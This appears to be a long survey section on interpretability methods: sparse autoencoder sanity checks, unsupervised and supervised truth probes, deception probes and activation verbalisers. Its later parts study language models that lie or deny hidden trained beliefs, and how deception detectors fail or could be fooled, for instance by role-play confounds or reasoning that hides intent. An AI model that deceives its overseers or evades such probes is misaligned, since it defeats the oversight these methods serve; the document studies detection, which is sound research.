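The first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and researchers who use the method objected to what readers were inferring from it. Several replies appear in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion from soon after the paper came out. One person quoted there, apparently Leo Gao, the first author of a well-known paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, blamed the evaluation methods and offered a strong bet that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse" than those from real language models.

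Another reply points out that Bricken and colleagues tried random weights in 2023, and that the explanation scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to explain. Its author had found a feature in a trained network that tracked position in the text, and thought a random network would not have one. A third reply reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure.

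The entropy results support these replies, which defend the autoencoders but not the scores. The paper's current title refers only to the metrics, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders capture nothing that training added. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a high average explanation score isn't enough to show that the network learned a dictionary's features.

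### Randomising the dictionary instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with a dictionary size and number of active features that matched those used to generate the data.

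When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real features, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. An autoencoder can miss most of the directions and still rebuild the activations fairly well, partly because rare directions contribute little variance. The simulated frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.0003% to 6%, so the most common 9% of directions accounted for nearly 60% of all occurrences.

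That can't explain the results when all directions were equally common. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of activations instead of within each one, closely matched just three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to find the directions. The other designs had learned a different dictionary that rebuilt the activations reasonably well. This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true features, even when the activations really are sparse sums of features.

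In their experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above, where 1 means the directions are identical.

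They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, automatic explanation, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Causal editing swaps feature strengths between two inputs. For example, an edit to *Paris* that uses strengths from *Tokyo* should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

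In their headline comparison, the random versions score 0.87 for explanation, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the fully trained versions score 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. But the random versions' probing and editing scores come from different versions. The table shows results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
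| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No random version matches full training on every measure. The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the 0.554 for fixed directions is poor. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which is too close to 0.5 to allow much comparison.

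The version that matches full training on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training is free to choose it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any particular true feature, but $d$ can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature through $u$. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions are extremely unlikely to align with true features, but their calculation requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between a feature and one of the starting points. When they tightened the limit to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. With the directions completely fixed it was 0.562 (0.554 in the table, where the random directions follow the spread of real activations). This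 pattern suggests that the learned part of each direction matters.

When only the directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the explanation and probing tests depend only on that. Fixing the encoder is therefore the stricter check for those two tests. With the encoder fixed, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for explanation. The probing score was 0.638, well below the score with full training but above the 0.5 for guessing. This check still uses activations from a trained network, so it can test whether the autoencoder's training affects a score, but not whether the network's training does.

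Across the two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each version, there could also be real differences in the other comparisons that were too small to detect. Korznikov and colleagues describe the random versions as both "competitive" and "matching", but "competitive" is fairer. They call their work a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders, and suggest that any new design should have to clearly beat all three random versions.

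The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use two of SAEBench's other measures, and that the rest are noisier and worse at separating good autoencoders from bad ones than the field had assumed. With such measures, a trained dictionary and a partly random one could get similar scores even if one was much better.

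### Cases where training made a clear difference

Bricken and colleagues' random network looked very different from their trained one. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the overall distribution of weights the same, and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. It produced many features for single tokens, such as *span*, *file* and *nature*. Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. The comparison relied on their judgement, but it agrees with Heap and colleagues' entropy results.

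Board games allow a more objective test because the state of the board is always known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on language models that had been trained to predict moves in chess and Othello transcripts. For each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, they found the feature that best detected it and recorded that feature's F1 score. They called the average of these scores coverage. They also tried to reconstruct whole boards using only features that were right at least 95% of the time on a separate set of games.

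| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In chess, the trained networks do much better than the random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are sparse in the data, whereas useful chess concepts may not be. The choice of score probably matters at least as much. A feature for one token can earn a high explanation score, but it helps little in reconstructing a board, because a knight that moved to f3 may have later moved away or been captured.

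This objectivity requires researchers to name the properties in advance, so the evaluation depends on the kind of labels that autoencoders were supposed to avoid. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. The reconstruction score also needs its own baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that when pieces still on their starting squares were included, chess reconstruction reached 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. So the 0.85 can't be read as the share of the board that the network had computed.

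The evidence from larger language models is more mixed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports explanation scores for autoencoders of 0.782 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.817 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.679 and 0.656 for random baselines. But the baselines took features directly from random feed-forward layers (the blocks that process each word separately), without an autoencoder. Features taken the same way from the trained feed-forward layers scored 0.710 and 0.751, so in this closer comparison training added only 0.03 in Gemma and about 0.10 in Llama.

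They also had a person inspect 50 autoencoder features from Gemma without knowing where they came from. The annotator found a concept in nine and a superficial pattern, such as a particular word, in six, but couldn't interpret the other 35. The counts for the network's own feed-forward features were almost identical. Only one person did the rating, but these counts are hard to reconcile with an average explanation score of 0.782.

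Bricken and colleagues also argue from the effects of features on the model's output, which doesn't depend on how easy a feature is to describe. An autoencoder learns from activations without information about what the rest of the network does with them. If a feature's effect on the output fits the passages in which it is active, the match must therefore come from the network. Their DNA feature, for example, raises the probability of tokens such as *AGT* and *GCC*. When they held a feature at a high strength, the model wrote text that matched their interpretation of the feature.

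They also tested this automatically by having a language model read each explanation and judge which tokens the feature should make more likely. The model chose between tokens the feature strongly promoted and random ones. It was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for single neurons and 50% for guessing. Despite this average, many features could still have effects that don't fit their descriptions, so the test is most useful for checking features one at a time.

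## Probes for truth and deception

Researchers have no corpus of a language model's beliefs comparable to a treebank, which records how annotators analysed each sentence. To detect lies, they therefore have to decide in advance what a belief or a lie should look like in the model's activations. One approach assumes that beliefs follow the rules of logic and searches for a direction in the activations that satisfies the same rules. Another gets a model to produce honest and deceptive answers and trains a probe to tell them apart. The results of both approaches depend on what the researchers assumed about truth or deception.

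### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to identify the knowledge stored in a model even when its output is false. They avoided human labels because people may not be able to judge the answers of more capable models.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as *Are cats mammals? Yes* and *Are cats mammals? No*. One text is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word, which a probe could easily pick up. To prevent this, the researchers compute the average activation for all the Yes texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the No texts. A linear probe turns each result into a number between zero and one. If $p^+$ is the number for Yes and $p^-$ the number for No, training minimises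 the average of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither number is close to zero. A pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, and a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has almost none.

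The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. If $p^+$ is 0.9 and $p^-$ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as yes. But the training doesn't determine whether high numbers mean true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. For one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found knowledge that the model's output didn't reflect.

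### Any yes-or-no property fits the loss

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few properties other than truth would meet its conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions does. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1-h(q)$. The loss is

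$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and all it does is count letters.

A second theorem covers probes that return numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing both numbers in a pair with one minus their value turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The pair is as inconsistent as before, but the answer changes from yes to no. This swap works on any set of questions, so for every CCS probe and any chosen pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The proof uses a corrected version of the second term of the loss. The original term favours low numbers, so in this example the swap would reduce it from 0.04 to 0.01.

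These theorems show that misleading solutions exist, not that training will find them, and the same is true of the proof that a flexible alignment map can match any algorithm to a network. A linear probe can only use properties that the activations make available to it, and the number of letters may not be one of them. But the theorems do show that a low loss is not in itself a sign of truth. Which property CCS finds depends on which properties are prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding prominent properties of their own.

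### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They used film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added the word *Banana* to a random half of the reviews and *Shed* to the other half. With activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes separated *Banana* from *Shed* perfectly instead, and others detected neither the sentiment nor the added word, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

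In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everybody copies, and then gave her opinion, which was random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word *positive* or *negative* in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer.

In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion of the text without stating it. It showed her classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. They did well on every other topic, so they hadn't failed to learn the task.

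Farquhar and colleagues also ran two simpler methods on the same activations, including principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most and uses no logical conditions. Its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The logical conditions therefore probably contributed little to CCS's success, which seems to have come mostly from the contrast pairs.

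A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answer, but CCS had picked out something else. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS would be directly helpful for AI alignment below 5%. They were less sure about other methods based on consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a different way of normalising the activations to deal with distracting features. But a model that can predict what many kinds of people would say probably represents many consistent sets of opinions, and better normalisation can't show which of them is the model's own.

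### Truth probes and the word *not*

Labels solve this problem only if the labelled statements separate truth from every property that resembles it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements about cities, animals, companies and other topics. The probes did well on topics left out of their training data, which suggested that they detected a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements such as *The earth doesn't orbit the sun*. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the fourth-last layer of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

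| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on a topic left out of training | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Negated statements, with almost no negation in training | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Negated statements, after training on the ordinary versions and on negations from the other topic | 56.8 | 62.9 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. A probe that ignored *not* would have scored about 18% on negated facts, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the version without *not*. The probe scored 37.3%, so it responded to *not*, but far too weakly.

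Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more examples of negation would probably help. Their deeper objection is that researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. Among such statements, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks or can easily be confirmed online. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score well, and the difference would matter only for claims that people can't check, which are the ones a lie detector is for.

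Logic can't separate these candidates either. For a statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1.$$

"True and commonly believed" is therefore as consistent under negation as truth is. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs of ordinary and negated sentences, its loss was close to zero but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe returned 0.968 on average for ordinary sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect *not*. Subtracting each group's average is meant to prevent this, but it equalizes the groups' average scores only under a linear probe. This probe had a hidden layer, so it could still separate them. They report similar results for the other designs they tried.

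### Where truth probes stand now

Later work has partly fixed the failure on negation. *Truth is universal* (2024) presented a classifier designed to handle negation. It distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more realistic lies with 95% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that performance on negation also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, while probes in the middle layers ranked the statements correctly.

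One explanation is that the early layers represent whether two things are associated, as *Paris* and *France* are, and only later layers take account of the word *not*. A probe on layer 6 would then appear to detect truth very well if it were tested only on sentences without *not*.

The wording of statements explains only part of the success of truth probes. Garg compared the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on Llama-2 in 2023 with a classifier that was given only the words and short phrases in each statement. The classifier performed close to chance on most of the datasets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, it scored 0.49, while the probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored 0.97. Number comparisons and translations share hardly any wording, so this is good evidence that the activations represent something more general than wording.

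Another of Garg's comparisons, between statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller, is less favorable to the probes. The wording classifier scored 0.00 because the same pair of numbers makes one kind of statement true and the other false. The probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger. Both beat the wording classifier, but 0.07 is far below chance, so the smaller model's probe had learned something that reversed along with the wording. The larger model's probe did only slightly better than chance.

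Truth may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that separate true from false statements in many domains and others that work in only a few. Pushing activations along the domain-specific directions made the models more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing them along the most general direction made performance slightly worse. A universal lie detector would rely on the general direction, which the models may encode without using.

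Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, note that probes are often more accurate than the model's own output, and that some researchers had concluded that models "lie" when the two conflict. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned from labels that were not used to produce the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he neither believes them nor acts on them.

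### How researchers label deception

A deception probe needs a definition of deception as well as of truth. Some researchers look for lies, meaning statements that a model makes but believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that this equates deceiving with lying, and shows that some models can mislead without saying anything false. Others want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Detecting this also requires a claim about the model's goals.

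The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), its training data paired statements of fact with system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation) that encouraged either honesty or deception. The Apollo researchers cut the last five words from each statement and trained a linear probe on the activations for the last five remaining tokens. The labels therefore recorded which kind of instruction the model had received, and the probe was mostly trained on activations from before the statement became true or false.

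Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and got a catch rate of 73.2% after correcting it. When deception is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 answers in a set of 100,000 were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

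With labels like these, a probe may learn to detect the instruction, or the role-play it produces, rather than deception. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for "I am playing a character" and one for "what I am saying is false". Honest training examples are (0, 0). Deceptive ones are (3, 1) because the role-play signal is stronger. The probe computes a weighted sum and flags anything above 0.5. Many pairs of weights give the deceptive examples a score of 1, and the usual penalty on large weights selects the smallest pair, (0.3, 0.1).

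| Test case | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie told in character, as in training | (3, 1) | 1.0 | yes |
| True statement made in character | (3, 0) | 0.9 | yes |
| Lie told without role-play | (0, 1) | 0.1 | no |

The researcher can't detect the problem from the training data, because the two entries always rise together there. More examples of the same kind would leave the weights unchanged. The researcher needs true statements made in character and lies told out of character, and such lies are hard to find.

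### Why reliable examples are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. One reason is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex, as when a stick insect misleads birds without intending to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to make Alice believe something. Researchers would need to test many variations of the scenario to find out which of these the model has learned.

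Role-play also makes deception hard to label. One test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, beginning with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

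A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise in the same conversation. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role easily. A researcher who labelled the first case a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name might be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

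They consider several ways around these problems, including labelling answers by the reasoning that many models write out before responding. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, its answer can clearly be labelled deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write out its intention, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting talk of deception in the text. Written reasoning may also become weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues warn that future models may deceive without writing out their intentions, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, note that models are becoming more capable even without written reasoning. Probes are an obvious alternative to reading that reasoning, which makes it more important to know what they detect.

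A deception probe trained on simple cases might work on serious ones, but nobody can check without labelled examples of serious cases. Smith and colleagues don't claim that deception probes fail.

### Checking what a model believes first

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to create better test cases. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One kind had learned that the user was a woman. Asked to translate *I went to the bakery* into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending, but it said no when the user asked whether it knew their gender. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. They also tested whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of question. Among the versions trained to assume either gender, those based on the newer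 Qwen used the trained gender in 78% of such cases, and those based on the older one in 60%.

They compared these trained lies with lies that a prompt led models to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
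|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes do better on AUROC, which depends only on whether lies score higher than honest answers. Part of the fall in balanced accuracy must therefore come from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations.

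The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the behaviour involving the user's gender with a prompt instead of training, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still scored close to chance. Something about this kind of lie was therefore enough to make the probe fail, even without training. The probe that used a follow-up question scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably explains its decline.

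A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected the lies by looking for evidence in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. To prove that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers must already be able to detect the lie, so the test cases can include only lies that some method has caught. They also surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, which makes both good and bad results on those models hard to interpret.

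The strongest evidence in favour of deception probes comes from the experiments that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026. The researchers avoid the question of intent and label only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
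- The model says it when asked neutrally, and contradicts it only when something in the prompt gives it a reason to.
- The model could not have done well on its training data without learning it.

For the second kind, they asked multiple-choice questions without any pressure and kept those the model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they labelled the new answer a falsehood, even if it was correct. They trained the probes mostly on examples of the first kind, whose labels anyone can work out from the text, and tested whether the probes also worked on the other two. The probes distinguished falsehoods from honest answers well in most of these tests, including on several of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained.

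The labels make this result harder to explain away than earlier ones. Two models can deny having the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it, and a probe that had learned only the wording of lies couldn't tell the two denials apart. The second ground still depends on the hint not changing the model's belief. A model might take the hint as evidence and revise its belief, as Gemini apparently did about its name, and its answer would then be sincere.

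### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools return sentences instead of a score. They feed the activations of one language model, the target, into a second one, the verbaliser, along with a question such as "What is the currency of this country?" Because the verbaliser answers in ordinary language, it is the most flexible kind of probe, but it also contains a great deal of knowledge of its own.

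*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such answers reveal anything that the target's input text doesn't. The study covered two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation for a single token and usually needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations for a whole text. The baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question but no activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including currencies, the sports that athletes play and the companies that make products.

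| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and was marked correct if any of them contained the right word. On average, access to the activations brought no advantage, although in Llama LIT beat the baseline by 7 and 8 points on two kinds of fact about athletes.

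The verbaliser might be recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. Li and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text, then giving the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Llama scored 0.82 on questions about currency, compared with 0.79 for LIT, and did about as well as LIT on most of the other questions. The activations therefore contain enough of the input to explain most of LIT's success. LIT may work differently, but these benchmarks can't show that it does more than recover the input and answer from it.

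In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a target and a verbaliser with different knowledge. When the verbaliser had knowledge that the target lacked, it tended to answer from that knowledge. The language model that explained features of a random network by referring to authority produced a similar error. An auditor who used such a tool to check a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject could get a fluent and accurate answer that came entirely from the verbaliser.

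### Which controls the studies ran

The table lists the controls that these studies describe. An empty cell doesn't mean that a study lacked the control.

| Study | Random labels | Random weights | Text-only baseline | Reworded inputs | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | | | The model's own answers | Several prompts per dataset; misleading examples | |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Random words added to the text | In the probe only | | Three prompts; invented opinions | |
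| Levinstein and Herrmann | | | | Negated statements | |
| Garg | | | Classifier that sees only the wording | Tests on other topics | |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | | | | Negated statements | |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | | | | | Pushing activations along truth directions |
| Cooney and colleagues | | | Language model reading the answer and reasoning | Other follow-up questions | |
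| Hollinsworth and colleagues | | | Language models reading the conversation | Other follow-up questions | |
| Li and colleagues | | | Same model given the input text | | |

The words *Banana* and *Shed* are the closest thing here to a control task. They test whether a method picks something arbitrary when a better answer is available, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random labels. This kind of test suits a method that uses no labels.

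Farquhar and colleagues randomised the probe's weights, which gives a baseline for the method but doesn't show what the network's training contributed. Testing a copy of the network with random weights would be especially informative for probes trained on instructions to lie. This copy would have no beliefs, but its activations could still contain information about earlier words, including the instruction. If a probe could separate "honest" from "deceptive" activations in that copy, it would be detecting the wording of the prompt.
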